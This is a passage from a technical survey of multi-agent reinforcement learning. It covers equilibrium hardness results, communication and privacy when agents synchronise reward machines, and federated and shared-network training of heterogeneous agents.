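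Even in the favourable case, the bounds are far too large to be practical. With d = 500, the factor d⁵ in Dai and colleagues' bound is already about 3 × 10¹³. Separate tables handle this case with far fewer samples, so the linear methods are useful instead for tasks where teammates matter but a few features can summarise their influence.

### Learning without regret

An agent's regret is how much less reward it earns during training than the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned. In games with a single decision, each agent can run a bandit algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero. The average of their play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. V-learning applies this idea at each state, but its guarantee covers only the policy it assembles after training, not the agents' regret while they learn.

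Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) prove in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that, in general, no polynomial-time algorithm gives every agent vanishing regret, even if the game is known and the number of agents is small and fixed. This result assumes that PPAD-hard problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, have no polynomial-time solution, as most researchers believe. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, however much computation is available.

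Both results hold even if one central program controls all the agents, so the difficulty doesn't come from separate training. In each episode, the agents follow a set of individual policies, and after K episodes their average play is a mixture of K such sets. If every agent had low regret, this short mixture would be a coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues show that anyone who could compute such a mixture could also compute Nash equilibria of ordinary games, a hard problem. V-learning avoids this difficulty because it draws a new visit at every step, so its final policy can combine far more than K sets.

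The hardness result measures an agent's regret against policies that may use the whole history of an episode. Earlier work had found efficient algorithms for a weaker form of regret, measured against policies that depend only on the current state and step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that if policies cannot depend on the step, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players who take turns.

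### Teams with one reward

The hardness result concerns games in which the agents' rewards may differ. Markov potential games are an exception. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, the change in that agent's expected reward equals the change in Φ, a single function of the joint policy. Every team with a shared reward qualifies, because Φ can be the team's expected reward.

Independent learners in such a game can't cycle through the same policies if every change must raise the team's reward. One agent at a time learns a better policy while the others keep theirs fixed, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. It adopts the new policy only if this raises the team's reward by at least ε. The total reward can't exceed H, so the team makes at most H/ε changes, or 100 if H is 10 and ε is 0.1, and then stops close to a Nash equilibrium. A 2021 method of this type by Song and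 colleagues needs about N²H⁴SA/ε³ episodes, and Cui and colleagues' version with linear features needs N²H⁷d⁴/ε³.

These bounds don't grow exponentially with the number of joint actions, but Song and colleagues' bound still contains S. The equilibrium can also be poor. In the climbing game, for example, one equilibrium gives a reward of 7, although 11 is available.

Reaching a good equilibrium depends on exploration. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) shows how exploration can get exponentially worse as the team grows. It studies a method in which each agent repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that do well against its teammates' current behaviour. This method converges to a Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many states and actions and the updates are exact. When actions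 are continuous, practical versions usually restrict each agent to drawing its actions from a normal distribution.

In their example, each agent picks a number. Numbers near −0.5 and 0.5 earn a reward, and those near −0.5 also give the agent at most a 0.5 per cent chance of completing its part of a much more valuable team goal. A penalty grows with the number's distance from zero. The agent draws its numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, which cannot split into two peaks, so the penalty narrows the curve until the agent hardly ever tries −0.5. The probability that an agent ever completes its part during training is at most 0.45. The team reaches the goal only if all N agents complete their parts at once, so the probability that it ever does is at most 0.45ᴺ, or about one in 3,000 for ten agents.

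Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a diffusion model, a neural network that can represent a distribution with several peaks, and report better results on four sets of benchmarks. Their convergence theorem still assumes that every agent observes the full state.

### When distant teammates hardly matter

One way to reduce the state term is to ignore teammates whose influence is weak. Suppose the agents form a network and each one can directly affect only its neighbours. If every agent acts on its own local state, a change in an agent κ + 1 links away cannot reach this agent for κ + 1 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, all such distant agents together can change its expected discounted reward by at most

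γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)

An agent can therefore learn its values, with limited error, from the states and actions of teammates within κ links. Qu, Wierman and Li developed this approach in 2020. Hu and colleagues extended it to reward machines in 2021, in *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines*. Each agent has its own machine and, unlike in DQPRM, neighbours may affect one another's movements. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially as κ grows. The method approaches a joint policy that small changes can't improve, but it may not be the best one.

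Discounting alone gives a weak guarantee. At γ = 0.9, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 10. Ignoring agents more than two links away could change that total by up to 7.3, and ignoring those more than 20 links away could still change it by up to about 1.1. Ignoring distant agents is useful when influence also weakens at each link. This may be why agents in Syed and Bai's warehouses performed almost as well when their critics ignored influences beyond two steps.

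The size of the table still grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. A neighbourhood of three agents on the buttons grid already needs a table as large as that task's full joint table, so the tables are much smaller only when a big team has small neighbourhoods. The network must also stay fixed, as it does for rooms in a building but not for robots that move around a shared grid.

### Values that nearly add up

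Another approach is to measure how far a team is from one whose values split. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, consider teams whose reward is a sum of individual rewards and ask when the value of a given joint policy is also a sum, with one term per agent. Independent agents satisfy this, but the exact condition is weaker. For two agents A and B, the team's transition matrix under the policy must have the form

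P_AB = x₁ P_A⁽¹⁾ ⊗ P_B⁽¹⁾ + … + x_K P_A⁽ᴷ⁾ ⊗ P_B⁽ᴷ⁾

where the weights x₁ to x_K add up to 1 and may be negative. Each term describes two agents that move independently, and ⊗ multiplies their transition probabilities. Chen and Peng call the agents separable if such a sum exists and entangled if it doesn't, by analogy with quantum physics. They prove that the value splits for every choice of individual rewards exactly when the agents are separable.

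Agents can be separable even when their movements are correlated. Suppose the weather at each step is good or bad with equal probability, and two delivery robots both move faster in good weather. Their joint transition matrix is the average of two matrices, one for each kind of weather, and within each the robots move independently. Robot A's chance of reaching each cell doesn't depend on where robot B is, so its expected future reward doesn't either. If robot B can block a doorway, robot A's chances do depend on B's position, and the two are entangled.

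For entangled agents, Chen and Peng measure the distance from the team's transition matrix to the nearest separable one. The error from adding up individual values is at most proportional to this distance, which a designer can estimate from data. The team runs its joint policy, and each agent obtains its individual values by fitting a Q-function to its own states, actions and rewards. Ride-hailing companies such as DiDi and Lyft already dispatch drivers using sums of such values.

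The error is small for index policies, which score each agent on its own state and act on the agents with the highest scores. A dispatcher that can serve only some of its drivers at a time might use such a policy. The agents aren't independent, because whether one is chosen depends on the others' scores, but the total error grows only in proportion to √N, where N is the number of agents. The error per agent in a team of 10,000 is therefore a tenth of what it is in a team of 100.

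These results cover how to evaluate a policy that the team already has, not how to find a better one. The degree of entanglement depends on both the policy and the environment, so it can rise when the agents learn to respond to one another. A sum that is accurate for the current policy may therefore be inaccurate for a more coordinated one.

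## What agents must communicate and what they keep private

DQPRM trains each agent without any contact with its teammates. Once the agents act as a team, they must confirm shared events with one another, but Corazza and colleagues note that they need no other communication. The shared events therefore determine how many messages the agents send and how much they inevitably find out about one another.

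### Confirming a shared event

In Neary and colleagues' method, when an agent's local labelling function returns a shared event, the agent queries every teammate that shares the event to check whether their functions have returned it too. If they all have, these agents update their reward machines together; otherwise, none of them does.

This rule produces many messages if followed literally. An agent waiting for a teammate sends a query at every step, because its labelling function keeps returning the event. In the buttons task, agents 1 and 2 share Yellow, agents 2 and 3 share Green, and all three share Red. Suppose agent 1 reaches the yellow button after ten steps and agent 2 reaches the green button ten steps later. Agents 2 and 3 reach the red button after another ten steps, Red occurs one step later, and agent 1 then walks ten steps to the goal. By then agent 2 has queried Yellow ten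 times, agent 3 has queried Green 20 times, and agent 1 has queried both teammates about Red 21 times. With the replies, and the checks by the agents that press the buttons, the total is 156 messages.

The agents can avoid most of these by sending a message only when something changes. Agent 1 tells agent 2 when it presses yellow, and agent 2 tells agent 3 when it presses green. At the red button, agent 2 tells agent 3 that it has arrived, and agent 3 tells both teammates once it is there too. That makes five messages, plus one more whenever an agent steps off the red button too early.

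A central controller needs six messages at every step, two for each agent:

| Arrangement | Messages in the 41-step episode | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 246 | Length of the episode |
| Agents ask at every step | 156 | Time spent waiting |
| Agents announce changes | 5 | Number of shared events and of agents that share them |

The controller's messages are also longer. A position on a grid of 100 cells takes seven bits and a move takes three, so the controller exchanges 1,230 bits in total. Naming one of the task's eight events takes three bits, so the five announcements take 15 bits.

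In the ten-agent rendezvous, one agent could collect nine arrival announcements and send nine confirmations, for a total of 18 messages over the whole episode, whereas a central controller would need 20 messages at every step.

An agent can sometimes learn of an event from the environment instead of from a message. In the Generator Task, a barrier disappears when agent 1 unlocks the door, so agent 2 can detect the event with its own sensors.

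### Lost and late messages

If the agents ask at every step, a lost message usually only delays them. Agent 1 stays on the yellow button, neither machine moves, and the agents try again at the next step. If half of these attempts fail, confirmation takes two attempts on average. The agents have practised this kind of waiting, because training simulates a confirmation on only 30 per cent of steps.

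Announcements need less communication but are less reliable. If agent 1 announces Yellow once and walks away, and the message gets lost, agent 2 waits forever. Agent 2 could acknowledge the message, but the acknowledgement can get lost too, and then agent 1 cannot determine whether agent 2 has moved on. The last acknowledgement can always get lost, however many the agents add, so no protocol on an unreliable channel can guarantee that both machines move together.

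A late message does little harm if it reports something permanent, such as a press of the yellow button, but is more dangerous if the report can go out of date. Suppose agent 2 reports reaching the red button, then steps off and reports that too. If only the first message reaches agent 3 in time, agent 3 will confirm Red while standing there alone, and agent 1 will set off for a region that is still closed. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) studies delayed messages in cooperative multi-agent learning.

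The theorem that connects the automata to the agents' behaviour on the grid assumes synchronisation, so it no longer applies when communication fails. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 receive the confirmation of Red but agent 3 does not. Agent 1 walks to the goal and the team succeeds, although agent 3's machine never finishes. If this happened in every episode, the team's success rate would be 1 and agent 3's would be 0, which violates the theorem's upper bound. Communication failures don't affect the bisimilarity test, because it compares only the automata and doesn't involve messages.

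*Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* identifies which shared events an agent can permanently lose without spoiling the division of the task. The agent must be neither the one that detects the event nor the only one that passes it on. After the loss, the task must still meet the usual conditions for dividing an automaton. In particular, whenever the order of two events matters, some agent must still observe both.

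Under these conditions, the buttons task has no redundant links. Only agent 2 observes both Yellow and Green, only agent 3 observes both Green and On3, and only agent 1 observes both Red and Goal. If agent 3 also observed Yellow, agent 2 could stop observing it and the automata would still enforce the right order. This would require one extra message per episode, from agent 1 to agent 3.

*Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) models agents as players in a game and proves that losing one communication link between two agents can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, even if the two barely affect each other and however an agent compensates for the missing information. Problems are more susceptible when agents have more actions to choose from. This is a worst-case result, and the paper also identifies a few limited settings in which communication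 failures do no harm.

### Planning for silence

Another approach is to choose a policy that depends little on communication. In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) study teams that normally share their states at every step and agree on a joint action. If communication fails, each agent switches to "imaginary play". It starts from its teammates' last known states, and at each step it draws a joint action from the team's policy, carries out its own part, and simulates its teammates' next states. When communication returns, it replaces the simulated states with the real ones.

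Imaginary play works well if the agents' behaviour depends little on one another. Karabag and colleagues measure this dependence by the total correlation

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_N) − H(X)

where Xᵢ is agent i's path, X is the joint path and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If the paths are independent, C is zero. The team's success rate without communication is at least

V_full − √(1 − e^(−C))

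where V_full is its success rate with full communication.

For example, suppose two robots must go through different valleys and a shared coin toss decides which robot takes which. Each robot's path has entropy log 2, and so does the joint path, so C = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Without communication, each robot tosses its own coin, and half of the time they choose the same valley. If they always collide there and otherwise always succeed, the success rate falls from 1 to 0.5. The bound guarantees only 0.29. If the robots instead agree beforehand on which valley each will always take, C is zero and the success rate stays at 1 without communication.

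The bound is also conservative when dependence is small, since a C of 0.01 still allows the success rate to fall by 0.1. If communication fails independently at each step with probability q, qC replaces C and the bound improves. With q = 0.1, the robots with the shared coin are guaranteed a success rate of at least 0.74.

To find suitable policies, Karabag and colleagues maximise the success rate minus penalties for long paths and for an upper estimate of C. They tested the method on two robots that must pass each other, each taking one of two valleys. A policy that did not account for the risk of communication loss sent both robots through the shorter valley, where they took turns. It succeeded 99 per cent of the time with communication and 82 per cent without. The policy with low dependence sent them through different valleys and succeeded 97 per cent of the time with or without communication.

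(The abstract puts the low-dependence policy's total correlation at one-fifth of the other policy's, while the results section describes it as three orders of magnitude smaller.)

In this task, the ordinary policy, which does not plan for communication failures, did noticeably worse only when random failures affected more than 40 per cent of steps.

Unlike DQPRM, the method requires the planner to have a model of how every agent moves and to search the joint state space. The two-robot problem had 15,625 variables (125²), so a third robot on the same grid would raise the number to about two million.

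### One more shared event in the Generator Task

More communication can sometimes replace knowledge about the environment. Corazza and colleagues rely on the one-way ramp to make the Generator Task pass a relaxed version of the bisimilarity test. Neary and colleagues instead suggest adding events to the agents' local event sets when a task fails the test.

If agent 2 also observes Pipe, it observes all three events in the task, so none of its states merge and its projected machine is identical to the team's. After the sequence Door, Generator, Pipe, agent 1's machine still gives a reward of 1, but agent 2's machine is in the unsafe state and gives 0.

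The rewards now match on every sequence, if a machine with no transition for an event stays in its current state. Agent 2's machine gives a reward exactly when the team's machine does. The team can succeed only after both Pipe and Door have occurred, and agent 1's machine finishes as soon as both have occurred, in either order. So all the agents' machines have finished exactly when the team has succeeded.

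Whether the task passes the formal test depends on the definition of parallel composition. It passes under Neary and colleagues' definition, which allows a shared event only when every machine that shares it has a transition for it. Under Corazza and colleagues' definition, agent 1's machine can still move on Pipe after the accident but the team's machine cannot, so the task fails strict bisimilarity, although the difference never affects a reward.

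| | Agent 2 does not observe Pipe | Agent 2 observes Pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements from agent 1 in a successful episode | 1 | 2 |
| States in agent 2's machine | 3 | 6 |
| Depends on the one-way ramp | Yes | No |
| If agent 1 unlocks the door first | Agent 2 starts the generator during the flood | Agent 2 waits |
| What agent 2 learns about agent 1 | When it unlocks the door | Also when it closes the pipe |

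If agent 1 unlocks the door first, the team gets no reward with or without the extra message, and the relaxed test treats the two failures as equivalent. But without the message, the team also starts a generator in a flooded building. The message is therefore useful even if the causal knowledge is correct, because it protects the team from a mistake by agent 1.

A second announcement also adds a point of failure. If each announcement has a 1 per cent chance of being lost and the agents don't repeat it, the team's success rate is at most 99 per cent with one announcement and about 98 per cent with two. But if the second announcement is lost, agent 2 only waits.

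Karimadini and Lin turn this remedy into a general procedure. They first remove redundant sharing, then let agents observe more of the existing events until the task can be divided among them. Under their version of projection, sharing an event can fix one problem and create another, so finding the smallest number of new links may require an exhaustive search. They also give a simpler method that works for any deterministic task but may add more links than necessary.

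Their procedure does not create new events, but a designer could save a message here by adding one. Agent 1 could send a single "ready" signal once it has both closed the pipe and unlocked the door. Agent 2 would then know when it was safe to start the generator without learning when agent 1 did each job.

### What shared events reveal

Corazza and colleagues list privacy among the benefits of separate training, but they don't define it precisely or measure it.

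Agents trained with DQPRM don't have to share their positions, moves or Q-tables. In the buttons task, agent 3 needs no information about the yellow button.

But each shared event reveals something about the agent that caused it. If the yellow button occupies one cell, agent 2 learns from Yellow exactly where agent 1 is at that step. Agent 1 can move only one cell per step, so two steps later it must be in one of at most 13 of the grid's 100 cells. If agent 2 knows the map and assumes that agent 1 takes the shortest route, it can guess the cell much more accurately. Over many episodes, the timing of Yellow also shows how quickly and reliably agent 1 works.

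The way agents confirm events also affects what they reveal. When agent 1 asks its teammates about Red at every step, each answers separately, so agent 1 can tell when agent 2 or agent 3 is waiting on the red button, even though On2 and On3 are not in its event set. If the agents announce only the joint press, agent 1 doesn't learn when either teammate is waiting.

The designer knows much more than any agent, because the designer has to write the team's reward machine, assign the event sets and specify which positions trigger which events. In Corazza and colleagues' pseudocode, a single program trains every agent. Each agent could run its part of the training on its own computer, but the designer would still know the whole task.

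An agent's behaviour can reveal what happened during its training, even if it never sends a message. In *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023) point out that this is also true of independently trained agents. In *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) note that decentralised execution may provide some privacy as a by-product, but that research on it offers no privacy guarantee.

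### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal limit on what an observer can infer. It requires some randomness in whatever an agent releases. If v and w are two similar sets of private data, then for every set L of possible outputs,

P(output in L, given v) ≤ e^ε × P(output in L, given w) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small probability that the limit fails. If δ is zero and an observer initially considers v and w equally likely, the output can make the observer at most 73 per cent sure of either one when ε is 1, and at most 95 per cent sure when ε is 2.9.

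A simple way to make the answer to a yes-or-no question differentially private is to give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one otherwise. Each answer is then at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other, so ε = log 3, or about 1.1. Agents cannot synchronise with this noise, because a quarter of the answers about a shared event would be false.

*Differentially Private Multi-Agent Planning for Logistic-like Problems* (2020) was an early application to planning by several agents. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to agents that must tell one another their positions at every step. Each agent sends either its true position or a false one, chosen so that the reported path is always physically possible. If ρ positions are reachable from the last one reported, and the true position is among them, the agent reports it with probability

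1 / ((ρ − 1) e^(−ε/k) + 1)

where k is the number of positions in which two paths may differ and still count as similar. With ε = 1, k = 3 and five reachable cells, this is 26 per cent, and a random choice among the five cells would be right 20 per cent of the time.

They tested this on the two-valley task from *Planning Not to Talk*, where the results of the two papers can be put side by side:

| Policy | Full communication | No communication | Noisy positions, ε = 1 |
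|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Low dependence | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The first two columns are from Karabag and colleagues and the last is from Chen and colleagues, who computed their policies slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that noisy messages can be much worse than none. Under the ordinary policy, agents treat every reported position as true, so they respond to teammates who are somewhere else. With imaginary play, they would reveal nothing during execution and probably succeed more often. However, each agent would have to know how its teammates move, and Chen and colleagues want to keep that information private.

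They also tested four servers that must all return to normal operation without too many being offline or under repair at once. The low-dependence policy succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time even at the strongest privacy level. With truthful communication, it needed 3 to 6 steps, compared with 30 to 40 for the ordinary policy. The ordinary policy waited for particular combinations of server states before acting, while the low-dependence policy accepted a little more risk.

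Under this form of privacy, a trusted planner still knows every agent's model and the team's goal. The stated ε applies only to paths that differ in at most k positions. In the two-valley task k was 3, so for two routes that differ at 30 steps, the guaranteed factor grows from e to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A factor that large is too weak to hide which of two entirely different routes a driver took, though the guarantee can hide a short detour.

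### Private training with a team value

Gohari and colleagues protect the data that agents collect during training. Their starting point is VDN, which normally collects everyone's data in one place to train one neural network per agent. They observed that, because VDN adds up the agents' values, an agent's update depends on its teammates only through a single sum. Each agent i can compute

mᵢ = γ max Qᵢ(next situation) − Qᵢ(current situation, action)

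from its own data. Once it knows the team's reward and the total of all the mᵢ, it can update its own network exactly as VDN would.

The agents use secret sharing to compute this total without revealing their individual numbers. Suppose they work with remainders after division by 100, and agent 1's number is 12. It splits 12 into three shares, 47, 80 and 85, which add up to 212 and so leave a remainder of 12. It keeps one share and sends one to each of its two teammates. Every agent does the same, adds up the shares it holds and broadcasts the result. These results add up to the correct total, but a single share gives no information about the 12. The method is useful only with at least three agents, because in a team of two each agent can find the other's number by subtracting its own from the total.

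In a StarCraft battle with three units on each side, neither change noticeably affected VDN's win rate. The agents also did better than independent Q-learners, which share no data. A team can therefore keep its raw data local and still benefit from learning together, although its members have to communicate throughout training.

To stop the agents' behaviour from revealing their training data, Gohari and colleagues also limit the effect of each training record on the network and add random noise to the updates. With ε = 2.90 and δ = 0.00049, the agents achieved 80 per cent of VDN's usual win rate. Training was unstable, and the plotted win rate comes from saved versions of the networks that had done well in tests.

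The privacy guarantee covers a single training record, so it weakens when the same information appears in several. Gohari and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose data reveal its passenger's commute. If the same journey appears in ten records, the effective ε for all ten rises to 29, which is practically no protection.

Neither method covers the shared events of a reward machine. For those, an agent could delay its announcements instead of sending false ones. If agent 1 waits a random number of steps from 0 to 19 before announcing Yellow, agent 2 can detect a one-step difference in the time of the press only one time in 20 (ε = 0, δ = 0.05). It could still detect a ten-step difference half of the time. Delaying both Yellow and Green would add an average of 19 steps to the 41-step episode.

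## Agents with different sensors and abilities

Team members often differ in what they can sense and do. A drone can reach shelves that a wheeled robot can't, and in the Laboratory Task one agent detects only fire and the other only radiation. DQPRM needs no changes for such teams, because each agent has its own event set and a table of its own positions and actions. Suppose a wheeled robot has 100 cells and five moves, and a drone has the same cells at five heights and seven moves. The robot needs 500 entries per machine state and the drone needs 3,500. If a better drone replaces the old one, only the new drone has to train, provided that it can observe and cause the same events.

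Agents that share one neural network must use a common format. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the shared network has one output for each action in the largest action set. One task pairs a speaker, which can only send signals, with a listener, which can only move. If the speaker has three signals and the listener has five moves, two of the five outputs match none of the speaker's signals, and the program replaces them with the speaker's default action. A speaker that picks outputs at random to explore then takes its default action three times in five instead of one time in three.

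A joint table doesn't need this padding, because a joint action combines one action from each agent's own set. Different capabilities alone don't rule out a centralised policy, although Corazza and colleagues suggest that they may make one infeasible. A joint table for the robot and the drone has 1.75 million entries per machine state.

### Assigning events to agents

In Neary and colleagues' method, the designer chooses each agent's event set by hand. Smith and colleagues automated this step in *Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to Shah and colleagues, the automated method looks for event sets that pass the bisimilarity test and scores them on how small they are, how similar they are in size, and how useful the events are to the agents that observe them. LOTaD later adopted the first two criteria. The designer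 defines usefulness with a utility function, which gives a number to each pairing of an event with an agent. The designer can also require or forbid particular pairings.

Forbidden pairings can describe the agents' sensors. In the buttons task, each of the eight events can be assigned to any of seven groups of agents, which gives 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) possible assignments. Suppose only agent 2 can sense when it steps on or off the red button, only agent 3 can sense when it does so itself, and only agent 1 can sense the goal. That leaves Yellow, Green and Red to assign, in 343 possible ways. Thirteen of these pass the bisimilarity test, and all thirteen let every agent observe Red.

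Required pairings are just as important, because a division can pass the test and score well without being usable:

| Who observes Yellow | Who observes Green | Events for agents 1, 2 and 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | Agents 2 and 3 | 2, 5, 4 | Agent 1 has no reason to press the yellow button |
| Agent 1 | All three | 4, 4, 4 | Agent 2 can't observe when its path opens |
| Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 2 and 3 | 3, 5, 4 | None |

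The top row has the lowest average number of events, and the middle row has equal sets. Without a utility function, any weighting of the other two criteria therefore favours a division with one of these faults over Neary and colleagues' division in the bottom row. If the designer requires agents 1 and 2 to observe Yellow, four divisions remain, and Neary and colleagues' division has the fewest events.

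The search uses nothing that the agents learn about the environment, which is why Shah and colleagues' LOTaD tries several divisions during training.

### Learning the machine from experience

Both of these approaches start from a reward machine for the whole team, which a designer writes or a program generates from a logical formula. Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo argue that people often don't know a task's structure, and that a machine based on a wrong guess can mislead the agents (*Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks*, 2023). Their method lets each agent learn its own reward machine while it learns to act.

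An agent starts with a machine that has an initial state, a final state and no transition between them. The agent records the events of each episode. When it completes its sub-task, the recorded sequence counts as successful, and every shorter beginning of that sequence counts as unsuccessful. A logic-learning program called ILASP then finds the machine with the fewest states that reaches its final state on all the successful sequences and on none of the unsuccessful ones.

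Suppose agent 3 first succeeds with the sequence Green, On3, Red. A two-state machine that finishes at Red fits this evidence. If Red later occurs in an episode in which agent 3 hasn't completed its sub-task, the machine finishes too early. The program then adds the new sequence to the unsuccessful ones and looks for another machine, with more states if necessary. Each time the machine changes, the agent discards its Q-tables, which depend on the old machine's structure, and needs more samples to learn new ones.

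Ardon and colleagues tested the method on 7×7 grids, with five runs. In the buttons task, teams with learned reward machines and teams with hand-written ones both reached the maximum reward. Agent 2's learned machine left out the transition for stepping off the red button, which never helps to complete the task. Agents without reward machines learned more slowly, although their final policies took fewer steps. These agents never succeeded in the two-agent rendezvous task.

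Learning one machine for the whole team failed in both tasks. In the buttons task, ILASP reached its one-hour limit. In the rendezvous task, the team never succeeded in a million steps, so there was no successful sequence to learn from. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, and a team's machine usually has more states than any one agent's.

The designer still has a good deal to supply:

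| Method | Team's reward machine | Event sets | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neary and colleagues | Needed | Chosen by hand | None |
| Smith and colleagues | Needed | Found by search | Required and forbidden pairings, utility function |
| Ardon and colleagues | Not needed | Chosen by hand | A division into sub-tasks, and a signal when each agent completes its own |

All three methods also need labelling functions, and Ardon and colleagues warn that agents may fail to synchronise if these functions are noisy. Their method has no team machine for a bisimilarity test, so the team's success depends on how well the designer chose the sub-tasks.

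### The cost of not pooling experience

Training identical agents separately takes more samples than pooling their experience. If one agent needs n samples to learn a policy, N identical agents that pool their experience need about n in total, or n/N each. Agents trained separately need n each, or N × n in total. For ten agents and an n of 50,000, pooling takes about 50,000 samples and separate training takes 500,000. The increase is small compared with the number of samples a full joint table would need.

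Agents can also pool only part of what they learn, such as how to reach the meeting cell in the ten-agent rendezvous. If that stage takes half of the samples, pooling it reduces the total from 10n to 5.5n. The agents' values for this stage differ by a constant factor because their goals are at different distances from the meeting cell, so an average of their tables still ranks the moves correctly.

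Federated Q-learning pools experience without sharing the raw data. Each agent trains in its own copy of the environment, and from time to time a server averages the agents' Q-tables and sends the result back. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that when every agent can sample any state and action from a simulator, each of K agents needs at most about

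SA / (K(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithms. Twice as many agents need half as many samples each, which matches the simple arithmetic above.

The best bound for a single Q-learner contains (1 − γ)⁴, while the bound for pooling agents contains (1 − γ)⁵. At γ = 0.9, the bound for ten pooling agents is therefore no lower than the bound for one agent alone. The extra factor may come from the proof rather than the method, and earlier bounds were far looser. By Woo and colleagues' comparison, a 2022 result by Khodadadian and colleagues guarantees an improvement over a single learner on the buttons grid only with about 6 × 10¹⁹ agents. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) proves a similar speed-up for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and the number of communication rounds doesn't grow with the number of agents.

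### Differences that help and differences that hurt

Agents in identical environments can benefit from exploring differently. If two agents each stay in their own half of a grid, neither can learn the whole table of action values alone, but together they visit every entry. Woo and colleagues prove that this combined coverage is enough to learn the full table.

A plain average wastes some of this benefit. If agent 1 has raised an entry to 0.8 and agent 2 has never visited it, the average is 0.4. In the two-halves example, the bound for plain averaging is twice as high as it would be if both agents covered the grid evenly, which cancels the gain from having two agents. Woo and colleagues instead give more weight to the agent that has updated an entry more often. With these weights, their bound is the same as if one learner had processed all the data.

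Differences between the environments themselves are harder to handle, because the averaged table describes an environment that no agent is in. For example, two robots can each take a five-step route along a ledge or a ten-step route that is always safe. Robot 1 never falls from the ledge, while robot 2 falls 60 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.35 to either robot, while the ledge is worth 0.59 to robot 1 and 0.24 to robot 2. In the average environment, a robot falls 30 per cent of the time, so the ledge is worth 0.41. Both robots therefore learn to take the ledge, and robot 2's success rate drops from 100 to 40 per cent.

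Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, studied how such differences affect the speed of learning towards the averaged solution. Let κ be the largest gap between any agent's transition probabilities and the average, and let E be the number of updates each agent makes between averagings. The speed-up from adding agents holds while K(E − 1) is below about

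1 / (κε(1 − γ)²)

With κ and ε both 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 10,000 if we ignore constants, so ten agents could make about 1,000 updates between averagings. Above the threshold, each agent needs about SAκE / ((1 − γ)³ε) samples. This expression doesn't include K, so extra agents no longer help, and doubling E doubles the number of samples. This happens because each agent's table drifts towards the solution for its own environment until the next averaging. Wang and colleagues also proved that this slowdown is unavoidable for a wide range of learning rates.

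The choice of algorithm matters too. In *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), agents that pooled policy updates did better than federated Q-learners when their environments differed strongly. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that pooling speeds up SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the policy it is following, but that differences between agents introduce a bias.

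Agents can also pool only the part of a network that suits them all. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) tested this on simulated hopping robots with the same physics but different wiring, so that the same command had different effects. In one version, the robots shared the early layers of a network and each kept its own output layers. The next table gives the rewards after 400,000 steps per robot, as multiples of what a robot earned by training alone:

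| Method | Two kinds of wiring | Six kinds of wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Average the whole network | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| Share early layers, keep own output layers | 2.04 | 2.63 |

Averaging whole networks helped when several robots had the same wiring, but was worse than no pooling when all six robots were wired differently. The experiment had only three runs per condition.

### Shared and separate networks

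The same trade-off arises when a team acts in one environment. *MD-BED* (2026) proves that the best team with separate policies does at least as well as the best team with one shared policy, because separate policies can be identical. The proof compares the best possible teams, not how many samples the agents need to learn their policies.

*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) compares shared and separate networks on several benchmarks, with five runs each. A shared network did better in a foraging task and in StarCraft battles, where agents mostly need similar behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy together. Separate networks did better when each agent controlled a different part of one robot's body, such as its front or hind legs. *CocoRNA* (2026) reports that sharing a network slightly reduced performance in a task where agents design different parts of an RNA molecule.

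Kim and colleagues' own method is a compromise. It writes each weight matrix of a shared network as

W = U diag(s) Vᵀ

where U and V are the same for every agent and s is a list of numbers that scale the matrix's components. Each agent learns a mask that weakens or switches off some of these numbers. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights but only 256 numbers in s, so adding an agent costs little memory. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most of the tests.

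Other methods divide agents into groups that share a network. Christianos and colleagues did this in 2021, but Kim and colleagues found that such methods depend heavily on the data available when the groups form. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead periodically measures how the agents differ and regroups them.

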